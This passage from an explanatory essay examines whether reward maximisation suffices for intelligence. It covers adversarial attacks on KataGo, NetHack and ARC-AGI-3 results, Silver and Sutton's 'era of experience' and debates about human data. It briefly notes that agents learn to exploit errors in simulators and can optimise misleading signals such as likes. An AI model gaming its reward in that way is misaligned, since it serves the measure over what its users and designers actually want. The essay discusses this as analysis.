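The failures in Go are more awkward for the 2021 paper, because they occur in agents that had apparently succeeded. KataGo is an open-source program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent practised against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. It was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

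The opponent is a poor Go player whom amateurs can beat. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo behaves as though the ring were safe until it's too late to save it. Even when KataGo examined ten million continuations per move, it lost about 72% of the games. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the technique and beat a KataGo-based program in 14 games out of 15 without help from a computer. The opponent also occasionally beat two other Go programs that it had never practised against.

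Self-play helps explain how such a fault can persist. If rings of this kind decide one self-play game in 100,000, a program that misjudges all of them loses at most 0.001% of its games as a result, so correcting the fault would hardly raise its reward. But the same fault would make the program lose heavily to an opponent who builds a ring in every game.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the attack. KataGo's developers had added hand-made ring positions to its training, which stopped the original attack, but a newly trained attacker won 91% of games. The researchers then alternated for nine rounds between training attackers and training KataGo to resist them, but another new attacker won 81% of games. Finally, they replaced KataGo's network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer,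 which can relate distant points directly. An attacker beat that program in 78% of games. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring.

These failures don't directly contradict the hypothesis. "Reward is enough" argues that an agent must be able to handle every strategy when it can't tell in advance which one it will face. KataGo trained mostly against itself, so its environment didn't require this. DeepMind had met the same problem in StarCraft II, where it trained some agents in AlphaStar's league solely to expose the weaknesses of others.

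The blind spot does weaken the inference from high reward to ability. Silver and colleagues credit AlphaZero with understanding how local battles affect one another across the board. KataGo reached superhuman strength without being able to judge reliably whether a ring of stones can be captured, which is a basic part of that understanding. An agent can win with knowledge that covers the positions that usually arise but fails just outside them. Inferring an agent's understanding from its reward therefore requires testing the agent in situations that its training didn't produce.

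### NetHack and long play

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, comes closer to the variety of the natural world. The computer generates new levels for every game, and death is permanent. To win, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back out, which takes tens of thousands of moves. Hundreds of monsters and objects interact in ways that most people look up rather than discover.

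The NetHack Challenge, a contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, was open to programs of every kind. The organisers ranked them by the number of games won and then by median score, with 4,096 games per program in the final round. No program won a game. The hand-written programs did best, and *NetHack Is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports that their median score was more than four times that of the learned ones. The winner, AutoAscend, combined rules for fighting, eating, exploring and handling objects. It stayed on the upper levels until its character was strong enough to go deeper.

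That kind of patience is hard to learn from the score. An agent can collect early points by hurrying downstairs, but a weak character soon dies there, and the points for a long and careful game come thousands of moves later. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) showed a language model pairs of messages from the game, asked which event was better for the player, and turned its answers into a reward. An agent that received only this reward reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. Since the language model had learned from human text, the reward drew on human knowledge of which intermediate events matter.

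Other researchers started by training networks to imitate AutoAscend's games. Piterbarg and colleagues found that larger networks and more data were not enough to match AutoAscend. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models Is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, followed imitation with reinforcement learning. Their agent tended to forget how to play the later stages while it practised the opening, because it seldom survived long enough to reach them. Methods that kept it close to its earlier behaviour raised the best score for a neural network playing one type of character from about 5,000 to over 10,000.

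Language models without such training did far worse at first. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested them on a measure of progress through the game, and the best scored about 1.5%. That result is two years old and a poor guide to current models, which have become much better at other unfamiliar games.

NetHack counts against the conjecture as it stood in 2021. It offered a varied environment, a clear score and a fast simulator, yet the learning methods of the time lost to hand-written rules. Sutton's own essay gives reason to expect this in the short run. A learned program that overtook AutoAscend without copying it would vindicate the essay, but several of the best results since 2021 came instead from imitating a hand-written program or using advice from a model of human text. DiscoRL, which found its own learning rule and did well on NetHack, is a partial exception.

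### Learning an unfamiliar game

People usually work out the goal of a new video game within minutes. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a test of this ability with 135 puzzle games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action. There are no instructions, so the player must infer even the goal. The designers excluded letters, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys, so the clues that helped people in Dubey and colleagues' original game are missing. Apart from some easy opening levels, random play should solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it without having seen it before.

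An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a typical successful person. If the person completes the level in h actions and the agent takes a, the agent scores (h/a)², with at most a small bonus for beating the person. An agent that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The measure counts experience of the game and ignores computation. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game, an agent that matches people on the first level and fails the rest scores 6.7%.

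StochasticGoose won a preview contest in the summer of 2025 with a score of 12.58% on three private games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3* describes the agent as a simple reinforcement learner. It predicted which actions would change the screen and tried those more often, a method closely related to the novelty bonus. When the full test appeared in March 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, which is equivalent to matching people on the first level of about one game in thirteen and achieving nothing else. A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

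By November, three companies had models at or near the maximum score. The table combines scores from *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The companies' own set-ups also keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

| Model | Released or tested in 2026 | Standard set-up | Company's own set-up |
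|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Some of the early failure came from forgetting. The Decoder explains that the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from what remained. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since the two models ran under different conditions. Within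 the standard set-up, though, the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months is still very large.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the best account of how the model plays. Astra writes a compact notation for each game, recording where the objects are, what each control does and which moves should follow. This is in effect a symbolic world model, which Astra can revise when something unexpected happens. With its reasoning preserved, Astra at its highest effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

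Several independent teams reached similar results by making the world model explicit. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had unmodified language models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. Retrodict, an agent listed in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, scored 99.9%. It must show that a proposed rule fits the recorded history before it uses an action to test the rule. Those teams used the 25 public games, which are easier and whose designs anyone could study.

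Tufa Labs, which had led the previous year with a simple reinforcement learner, switched to a language model for the prize contest. ARC Prize reports that the team's leading entry in June used a small open model that played by writing and running Python code, and that the team found hand-made tools lowered its performance. Tufa Labs won the contest in December with 72.56%.

Machines no longer need far more experience than people to master games like those in ARC-AGI-3, although in March the benchmark seemed to show that they needed it to master anything new. The model does this efficient learning in its notes and reasoning, while its weights stay fixed. Those weights came from pretraining on human text and a great deal of reinforcement learning, both of which used far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. This slow training produced a model that learns quickly, much as evolution produced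 animals that do. The result answers the objection that nothing trained partly on reward can learn a new game from a little experience, but it doesn't show how much of that ability came from the reward.

The training may also have included similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that earlier tests in the series were beaten partly because developers trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, and reports that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code although no one had mentioned it. To reduce this risk, ARC Prize made the new test's private games unlike the public ones. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, welcomed Astra's symbolic world models but said that the key unknown was how robust they were. He expected trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize agrees that its games are a limited test, since their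 rules are deterministic and each has a fixed goal.

### Can a weak agent refute a claim about good ones?

Silver and colleagues can answer all these cases with their definition of a good agent as one that succeeds in maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". An agent that scores nothing on Montezuma's Revenge or dies early in NetHack is not good in this sense, so its failure can't refute a claim about good agents.

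The reply is a sound defence of the hypothesis, because a person who loses at chess doesn't disprove a claim about what winning requires. But it can't defend the conjecture, which is about what powerful agents will do in practice. If "powerful" means only that an agent ends up with high reward, the conjecture makes no prediction about any machine someone might build.

A defender who replies that KataGo is a weak maximiser, since a best possible player would not lose to an amateur's trick, also casts doubt on AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned in essentially the same way, and Silver and colleagues offer it as their main example of successful reward maximisation. Either self-play produces good agents, and good agents can have large gaps in their understanding, or it doesn't, and the evidence from Go is weaker than Silver and colleagues suggest.

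The conjecture stays testable if researchers measure an agent's power separately from the result in dispute. They could fix the algorithm, the computation and the amount of experience, show that the agent does well across many environments, and then try it on new ones chosen by someone else. ARC-AGI-3 has most of these features, with private games, a human baseline and a limit on actions. If agents kept failing under these conditions even with more and more computation, that would be evidence against the conjecture, though a better algorithm could still appear later.

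What each repair adds also matters. "Undiscovered algorithms" was a fair reply to Montezuma's Revenge in 2015, because the algorithms were later found, and novelty bonuses work in principle in any environment. Saved game states work only in simulators. Much of the progress on NetHack and ARC-AGI-3 came from human knowledge, supplied through hand-written programs or pretraining. The conjecture will gain support if later agents can do without that knowledge, but if harder environments require more help, reward contributes less than the conjecture implies.

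Silver and Sutton concede part of this in their 2025 paper. They write that the reinforcement learning agents of the AlphaGo period mastered simulators, where the problem is closed and the reward precise, but did not extend that success to the real world, where problems are open-ended and many rewards are hard to define. They attribute this limit to that generation of agents, and expect language models' broad knowledge, combined with learning from real experience, to overcome it.

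## Why do Silver and Sutton expect AI to return to learning from its own interaction?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*, Silver and Sutton predict agents that are as versatile as language models and also discover things for themselves. They argue that AI's two great recent successes each had only one of these strengths. AlphaZero discovered strategies that nobody had taught it, but only in board games. Language models can attempt almost any task that people write about, but they learned to do so from existing human writing.

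### Three periods

Silver and Sutton divide the field's recent history into three periods. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning mastered tasks that a computer could simulate and score. Most were games such as backgammon, poker and Go, but they also included turning a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. In the era of human data, researchers largely dropped this approach because models trained on vast amounts of text were much more versatile. In the era of experience, which they say is about to begin, agents will learn mainly from data they produce by acting, and this data will eventually surpass human data in quantity and quality.

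A chart in the paper shows the share of the field's effort and computation that goes into reinforcement learning (RL) falling when language models arrive, then climbing again. The chart is a sketch and isn't based on measurements. SemiAnalysis's estimates of training compute are consistent with the predicted climb. But more RL doesn't by itself mean that experience has replaced human data, because a company can spend its RL compute on training a model to please human raters.

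### Why human data might not be enough

Silver and Sutton first argue that developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong model. People write more text every day, but a model that can already do long division learns nothing from another thousand explanations of it. The paper adds that progress from supervised learning alone is "demonstrably slowing", but gives no figures.

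Imitation is also limited because no data set contains a theorem that nobody has thought of. Silver and Sutton say only that imitation alone "likely cannot" reach superhuman ability in many important subjects. Their caution is justified, because an imitator can surpass each of its teachers. Suppose three doctors each answer a yes-or-no question about a patient correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A model that learns from all three and gives the majority's answer is right 78% of the time, and adding more such doctors improves its accuracy further. But if all the doctors learned the same mistaken theory, the majority will repeat the mistake however many doctors there are, and somebody has to look at what happens to the patients to correct it.

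The new data must also keep improving as the agent does, so Silver and Sutton think any fixed procedure for generating artificial data will soon fall behind. Self-play is an example of data that improves with the agent. When two equal copies of a program play a game without draws, each wins with probability p = 0.5, and the variance of the result, p(1 − p), is 0.25, the highest possible. Against a fixed opponent that the program beats 99% of the time, the variance is about 0.01, and nearly every game only confirms the expected result.

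Outside games, an agent isn't guaranteed such a well-matched challenge. A stronger agent gets better data only if there is still something to learn in its environment and it is rewarded for learning it. The pebble collector in a room with a button would produce the same data forever. The 2025 argument therefore depends on rich environments as much as the 2021 one did.

Sutton has since called artificial training data "a big mistake" in Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with him and his former student. Javed's reason is that people have to decide which artificial data is good. To teach a drone to navigate by echolocation, experts would have to work out what data to generate, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need those experts. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, with good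 results. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulations wherever they differed from the road. His reply is a good argument about cost, but it implies that the method works for a company that can afford the engineers.

### Longer streams and more ways to act

Silver and Sutton propose to change how long an agent learns for, what it can do and observe, what it gets rewarded for, and how it thinks. The language models they criticise carry little or nothing over from one conversation to the next, and aim only at a good result in the current one. They want agents to have long streams of experience, as animals do. A health agent could follow a user's sleep, activity and diet for months through wearable devices and adjust its advice to the trends. A tutoring agent could follow a language learner for years. A science agent could try to discover a new material or reduce carbon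 dioxide in the air by analysing observations, running simulations and suggesting experiments.

An agent with a long stream of experience can take steps whose benefits come later. Suppose a tutoring agent has to choose between a pleasant chat and a test that exposes the student's weak grasp of verbs. It will choose the chat, which the student enjoys more, if it is optimizing only for the current session, but it will set the test if it is optimizing for next summer's exam.

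Silver and Sutton write in a footnote to the paper that an agent may adapt by any means, either by changing the weights of its network or by using its context (the text it is working with). By that definition, GPT-6 Astra was learning from experience when it worked out unfamiliar puzzle games in its notes. Sutton's own view is stricter. He complained to Sequoia that the weights of today's language models never change while people use them, and said that such a system no longer learns at all.

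An animal uses its muscles and senses both to deal with the world and to communicate, whereas a chatbot has only a dedicated channel for text. Silver and Sutton expect agents to operate computers through the screens and buttons that people use, and also by running code. Through digital interfaces, an agent could read environmental sensors, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. Models first learned to use such tools largely from human examples, and later from running code and observing the result. The prediction that agents would operate computers was the safest part of the forecast, since companies had already released prototypes that could do so.

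### Judging a recipe and tasting the cake

People usually rate a language model's answers without seeing what the answers lead to. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and contrast it with grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. A person can also supply a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted instead of judging the recipe by reading it.

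Suppose an agent proposes a chocolate cake with beetroot in it. An expert reads the recipe and gives it 3 out of 10, while people who eat the cake give it 8. An agent trained on the expert's scores will stop suggesting beetroot, and more training of the same kind can't correct the error, because nobody ever bakes the cake. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement imposes a ceiling in this way, since the agent cannot discover anything that its raters undervalue. But tasting takes longer. If reading a recipe takes a minute and baking one takes an hour and a half, an expert can judge 90 recipes in the time it takes to bake one.

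Many grounded rewards don't depend on anyone's opinion. The health agent's reward could combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity; the tutor's could be exam results; and a climate agent's could be measured carbon dioxide levels. The paper lists about two dozen such signals, including profit, energy consumption and likes. Even a signal that measures a real consequence can be a poor goal, as likes often are.

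The boundary between experience and human data is less clear than the names of the periods suggest. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, although people are part of that experience. They also count a material's strength in a simulator as a grounded reward, though people wrote the simulator and an agent will learn to exploit its errors. Their treatment of mathematics is harder to follow. They count training a model to reach answers that experts have marked as correct as a human-data method. Yet they cite DeepSeek-R1, whose training relied on checks against known answers, as a sign that the era of experience may have started. The model produced its own reasoning during that training, but people had supplied the answers used to judge it.

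An agent that maximised a single signal, such as step count, would be of little use to a person who wanted to learn Spanish. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward function that the user can guide. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number, the reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps if the user asks to become fitter, or return exam results if the user asks for help with Spanish. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network so that pursuing its rewards leads to more satisfaction. Optimisation thus happens at two levels, with the agent learning to increase the measured signals and the reward network learning which signals to use and how to combine them. If the user walks more but reports being exhausted, for example, the network can give more weight to sleep.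 An agent might receive thousands of measurements for every such report, so a small amount of human data could direct a large amount of learning.

### Thinking that need not resemble human thought

Language models reason by writing out a chain of thought, mostly in human language, before they answer. Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for this, and expect agents to find more efficient ones, perhaps symbolic or numerical. They also worry that a model that imitates human thinking will inherit its errors. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in objects, one trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each explanation by forming hypotheses and testing them on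 the world, and Silver and Sutton argue that an agent must do the same or become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

This history is a good argument for having agents run experiments but a weak one for having them think in non-human ways. The physicists who went beyond Newton reasoned in ordinary language and mathematics, as Newton had. An agent could likewise think in English and check its conclusions against measurements. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that AI systems may become harder to interpret as they move away from human ways of thinking, a drawback that experiments don't have.

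Silver and Sutton suggest world models as one way to connect an agent's thinking to the world. For example, a health assistant could use its model to predict how recommending a local gym or a health podcast would change the user's heart rate and sleep, and what the user would say next. It could then choose the better option, observe what happened and correct the model.

### What changed after 2021

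"Reward is enough" argued that one simple reward in a rich environment could produce intelligence. The 2025 paper briefly mentions that argument, then observes that pursuing one signal doesn't seem to suit an AI that people can direct towards any goal. A reward for pebbles might produce an intelligent agent, but it would pursue pebbles whatever its user wanted. The adjustable reward is meant to make the agent useful. Silver and Sutton do not withdraw the earlier claim, and the network that computes the reward still outputs a single number. A footnote adds that one can treat the user's feedback as the agent's one overall reward and the measured signals as an internal reward that serves it. Singh and colleagues had described evolution in the same way, with fitness as the overall reward.

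A larger change concerns games, which were the main evidence in 2021. Silver and Sutton concede that game-playing agents never moved from simulators to open-ended problems. They expect to close this gap by combining the generality of language models with learning from reward, and believe that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. They also expect a return to older RL methods, which had seemed unnecessary with human data because raters' judgements replaced learned value functions and imitation reduced the need to explore.

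Their examples still come from problems where a computer can score the result exactly, using the rules of a game or a proof checker. In the abstract of his November talk *The Era of Experience*, Silver (2025) called the transition "inevitable" and named AlphaZero, the theorem prover AlphaProof and DiscoRL as examples. None of these systems had to learn from real-world measures such as a user's sleep or a student's exam results.

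### Can a model without a goal be a starting point?

The 2025 paper leaves open whether an experiential agent should begin as a language model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton about this in September 2025, in the interview *Richard Sutton*. Patel thought that pretraining gives a model reasonable ways to approach problems, so it gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. On this view, pretraining supplies a good prior, a set of initial beliefs for experience to correct.

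Sutton disagreed. He considers having a goal the essence of intelligence, and said that a language model has none, because predicting the next token doesn't change the world. He argued that without a goal, no response is better than another, so there is no ground truth, and that a prior has to be a belief that can turn out to be true or false. When Patel pointed out that a model can say what it expects a user to reply, Sutton answered that the model isn't surprised by a different reply and doesn't change because of it. Patel countered that models do change course within a conversation, for example when they notice that their approach to a mathematics problem is wrong and start again.

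Sutton is right that pretraining is passive, but much of the training text describes what people did and what happened as a result. A model that can continue a sentence about a dropped glass has learned something about glass, though only from people's reports.

A model can also be a useful starting point even if it never had a goal of its own. Suppose the answer to a problem is a string of 20 characters, each a letter or a space. Random typing would produce it about once in 4 × 10²⁸ attempts. If a model trained on textbooks gets the answer right once in a thousand attempts, it will need a thousand attempts, on average, to get its first reward.

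The standard RLHF objective, with its price β on drifting from the starting policy π₀, makes the comparison with a prior exact. For a given prompt, the best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward in the place of evidence. Let β be 0.1, and let the right answer earn 1 and all others 0. If the starting model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1%, the best policy gives it 96%. If the starting policy is random typing, the best policy gives it only about 5 × 10⁻²⁵. So Patel's word "prior" is apt. But the same formula gives some support to Sutton's suspicion of human data, since an answer that the data made almost unthinkable stays very unlikely unless β is small.

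Patel also suggested that the models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics involves working out the consequences of known rules, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because if reinforcement learning can give a language model a goal in mathematics, the lack of a goal in pretraining doesn't rule out its having one elsewhere.

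Sutton's other objection comes from "The Bitter Lesson". He told Patel that starting with human knowledge need not be bad, but that in practice it always has been. His favourite example is AlphaZero's superiority to AlphaGo, and Silver used the same two programs to make the case in Google DeepMind's *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025). But the head start from human games didn't last in Go, where programs can practise very quickly. If AlphaGo Zero had played the 4.9 million games it needed one after another in the real world, at an hour each, it would have taken about 560 years. When practice is that slow, a head start from human knowledge could determine whether an agent learns at all.

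### Do people learn by imitation?

Patel argued that children learn by imitation first and from experience later. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which involves so many steps, from making bait to preparing the meat safely, that nobody could work it out alone. Each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed with Henrich's account but called such learning a small addition to trial and error and prediction, which people share with other animals. He thought anyone who understood a squirrel would be very close to understanding human intelligence.

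Sutton made his point more clearly to Sequoia. A child can hear that the capital of France is Paris, he said, but nobody can tell the child which muscles to move to say "Paris". Supervised learning would require those muscle movements as a correct output to copy. The 2021 paper had made a similar observation about a baby watching its mother.

Sutton seems right about the mechanism, but that doesn't make what people learn from each other a minor part of their intelligence. An apprentice seal hunter has to find the right movements by practice, but avoids generations of trial and error by seeing which steps to practise.

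After the interview, Patel still defended human data as a stage on the way to something else. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) compares it to the fossil fuels that let civilisation move on to renewable energy. Two months later he was more critical of what companies did after pretraining, when they bought special training environments to teach their models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) wrote that this whole approach "is doomed" if a human-like learner is really close. Such a learner would presumably pick up Excel on the job.

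### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, wrote the most developed reply to Sutton, *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He asks whether any single algorithm could learn everything from experience in the world. People usually cite AlphaZero and animals as evidence that one could. Karpathy considers Go, which AlphaZero learned to play, too simple and closed to be strong evidence about the real world. Animals, he argues, don't start from nothing. A zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it couldn't do if it began with random movements, as an untrained RL agent does.

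On this view, evolution has already produced most of an animal's abilities by the time the animal begins to learn. AI developers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain models on an enormous amount of text, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". Pretraining gives a model's billions of weights a sensible starting point for reinforcement learning. The resulting model is less like an animal than a ghost, an imperfect copy of what people have written.

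In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy described an early OpenAI project he had worked on to train an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, and rewards were too rare for it to learn anything. Developers now train such agents successfully, but they start with a language model. One failed project can't show that no other method would have worked, but the Atari agent failed at Montezuma's Revenge for the same reason.

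Patel objected that evolution doesn't pass on knowledge in the way that pretraining does. The human genome has about three billion letters, worth two bits each, while the brain has something like a hundred trillion connections. That is about one bit for every 16,000 connections, far too little to specify them all, so evolution must mostly supply a method of learning. Karpathy largely accepted this, but replied that pretraining gives a model both facts and general procedures, including the ability to learn from examples in its context. The model develops these procedures by learning to continue all kinds of patterns. He suspects that the facts are partly a hindrance because models rely on them too much, and he would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls the cognitive core.

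The comparison with evolution works better for those procedures than for the facts. Still, the genome seems able to encode some skills compactly, since a newborn zebra can run. Silver and colleagues had already conceded this in 2021 with their example of a newborn gazelle, so Karpathy's example doesn't refute them. It does raise the question of where a machine's innate knowledge should come from, and Karpathy's practical answer is human text.

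Karpathy disagrees with Sutton less than the contrast between animals and ghosts suggests. He agrees that animals don't learn by supervised learning, and that language models depend on people at every stage, from those who write the text to the engineers who choose the training tasks. He thinks there is a very good chance that more powerful ideas than the present ones exist, and mentions curiosity and self-play as things AI could still take from animals.

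### How much human data would Silver and Sutton use?

In their joint paper, Silver and Sutton accept the use of human data but object to systems that learn only from people. AlphaProof, their first example of the transition, began with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians before generating a hundred million of its own. In the conclusion, they write of building on "today's strong foundations".

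Five months later, Sutton told Patel that language models were "starting in the wrong place". By 2026 he sounded milder, telling Sequoia that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that it and learning "should be friends". He now describes language models as both a positive and a negative example of "The Bitter Lesson", because they made it possible to use far more computation but will eventually run into the limits of the internet. Javed, who co-founded a company with Sutton, said developers can pretrain models as much as they like, provided the models keep learning afterwards. But Javed doesn't think today's models can simply be converted to do this. He thinks developers would have to train a new one from scratch, with algorithms that also learn how to learn.

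Silver appears to have moved the other way. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that his company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for games. Its investors Huang and Lin summarise the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." A company press release, Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, promises a system that discovers knowledge "without relying on human data". Investors and press releases tend to simplify, so Silver may allow more exceptions. Taken literally, though, the plan rules out starting from human data the way AlphaProof did.

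Silver and Sutton may also differ about simulation. Huang and Lin write that Silver's agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". Sutton told Sequoia that any simulation is microscopic compared with the real world, and Javed added that agents should learn from simulators only if they build them themselves. An agent that never reads human text can still depend on human knowledge if people built the world it learns in, because they decided what it can discover there.

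## How could an agent keep learning from one unbroken stream of experience?

AlphaZero practised on millions of games and could start a new one whenever one ended, but a health agent that advises one person for a year can't restart that year. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn without such restarts, but most of the methods that succeeded in games depend on being able to start over many times.

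### What an agent loses without restarts

An agent in a single stream can't reset after a mistake. If it offends a customer, the customer is still offended when it tries again. It also can't find out what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose a speech raises a candidate's chance of winning an election from 45% to 55%. Simulating 500 campaigns with the speech and 500 without would show the difference clearly, since chance typically shifts the gap between the two win rates by only about 3 percentage points. An agent would learn almost nothing about the speech's effect from the result of one real campaign.

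The result also arrives months after most of the decisions that led to it. Even when a machine can check the task, a language model may write thousands or even millions of tokens before the check yields a single bit of information, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Developers make up for this by running huge numbers of attempts, which a single stream doesn't allow.

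Neural networks add two difficulties. One is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers have known about since 1989. A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, and each update reduces the error on current data without protecting earlier learning. A delivery robot that spends all winter learning to walk on ice may have lost its summer gait by spring. Mixing old data with new helps, but requires the robot to store the old data.

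The other difficulty is loss of plasticity. A network that has trained for long enough can become worse at learning anything new, which is a problem even when it doesn't need to remember what it learned earlier.

### Networks that stop learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, measured this effect in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They turned ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, before moving on to another pair. It trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and was then tested on 200 others. The 1,000 classes make about half a million pairs, so the tasks never ran out. Because the tasks did not get harder on average, falling scores would mean that the network was losing its ability to learn.

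By the 2,000th task, networks that had scored up to 88% on early tasks had fallen close to or below the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only very simple distinctions. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reported a fall from 89% to 77%. Changing the size of the learning steps, the network's design or the training algorithm affected when the decline began but seldom prevented it.

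A second experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The network started with five classes and received five more at a time, while still training on the old ones. At first, its earlier training made it more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes the earlier training began to hurt its accuracy, which by the end was 5% lower than that of the network trained from scratch.

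The most worrying result for reinforcement learning came from a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which was rewarded for moving forwards efficiently. It learned with PPO, a standard algorithm that companies also use to train language models on human feedback. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. It also failed when the friction stayed constant. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. An agent's data changes as its behaviour changes, so it faces a continual learning problem even when its environment stays the same.

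Many units in the failing networks had gone dormant. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If its weights drift until the input is always negative, small changes to those weights no longer affect the output, so training has no signal for reviving the unit. Other units became near copies of one another. The networks still had as many weights as before, but fewer of them were useful for learning something new.

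### Continual backpropagation step by step

Ordinary training starts with small random weights and then only adjusts them. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding a little randomness. Each update has four steps:

1. The network adjusts its weights in the usual way, to reduce its error.
2. The algorithm updates a running score of each hidden unit's usefulness, u ← 0.99u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the sum covers its outgoing weights. A unit scores highly if it sends strong signals to the next layer.
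3. A counter for each layer goes up by a small fraction ρ of the number of units that are old enough to replace.
4. When the counter passes 1, the algorithm resets the old unit with the lowest score. The unit gets new random incoming weights, outgoing weights of zero and an age of zero, and the counter goes down by 1.

Because the new unit's outgoing weights are zero, adding it doesn't change the network's output. But its score is also zero, so it would be the next one replaced if the algorithm didn't protect new units for a set number of updates. Replacement is slow. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, ρ was 0.00001 and the last layer had 512 units, so the counter rose by about 0.005 per update and the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

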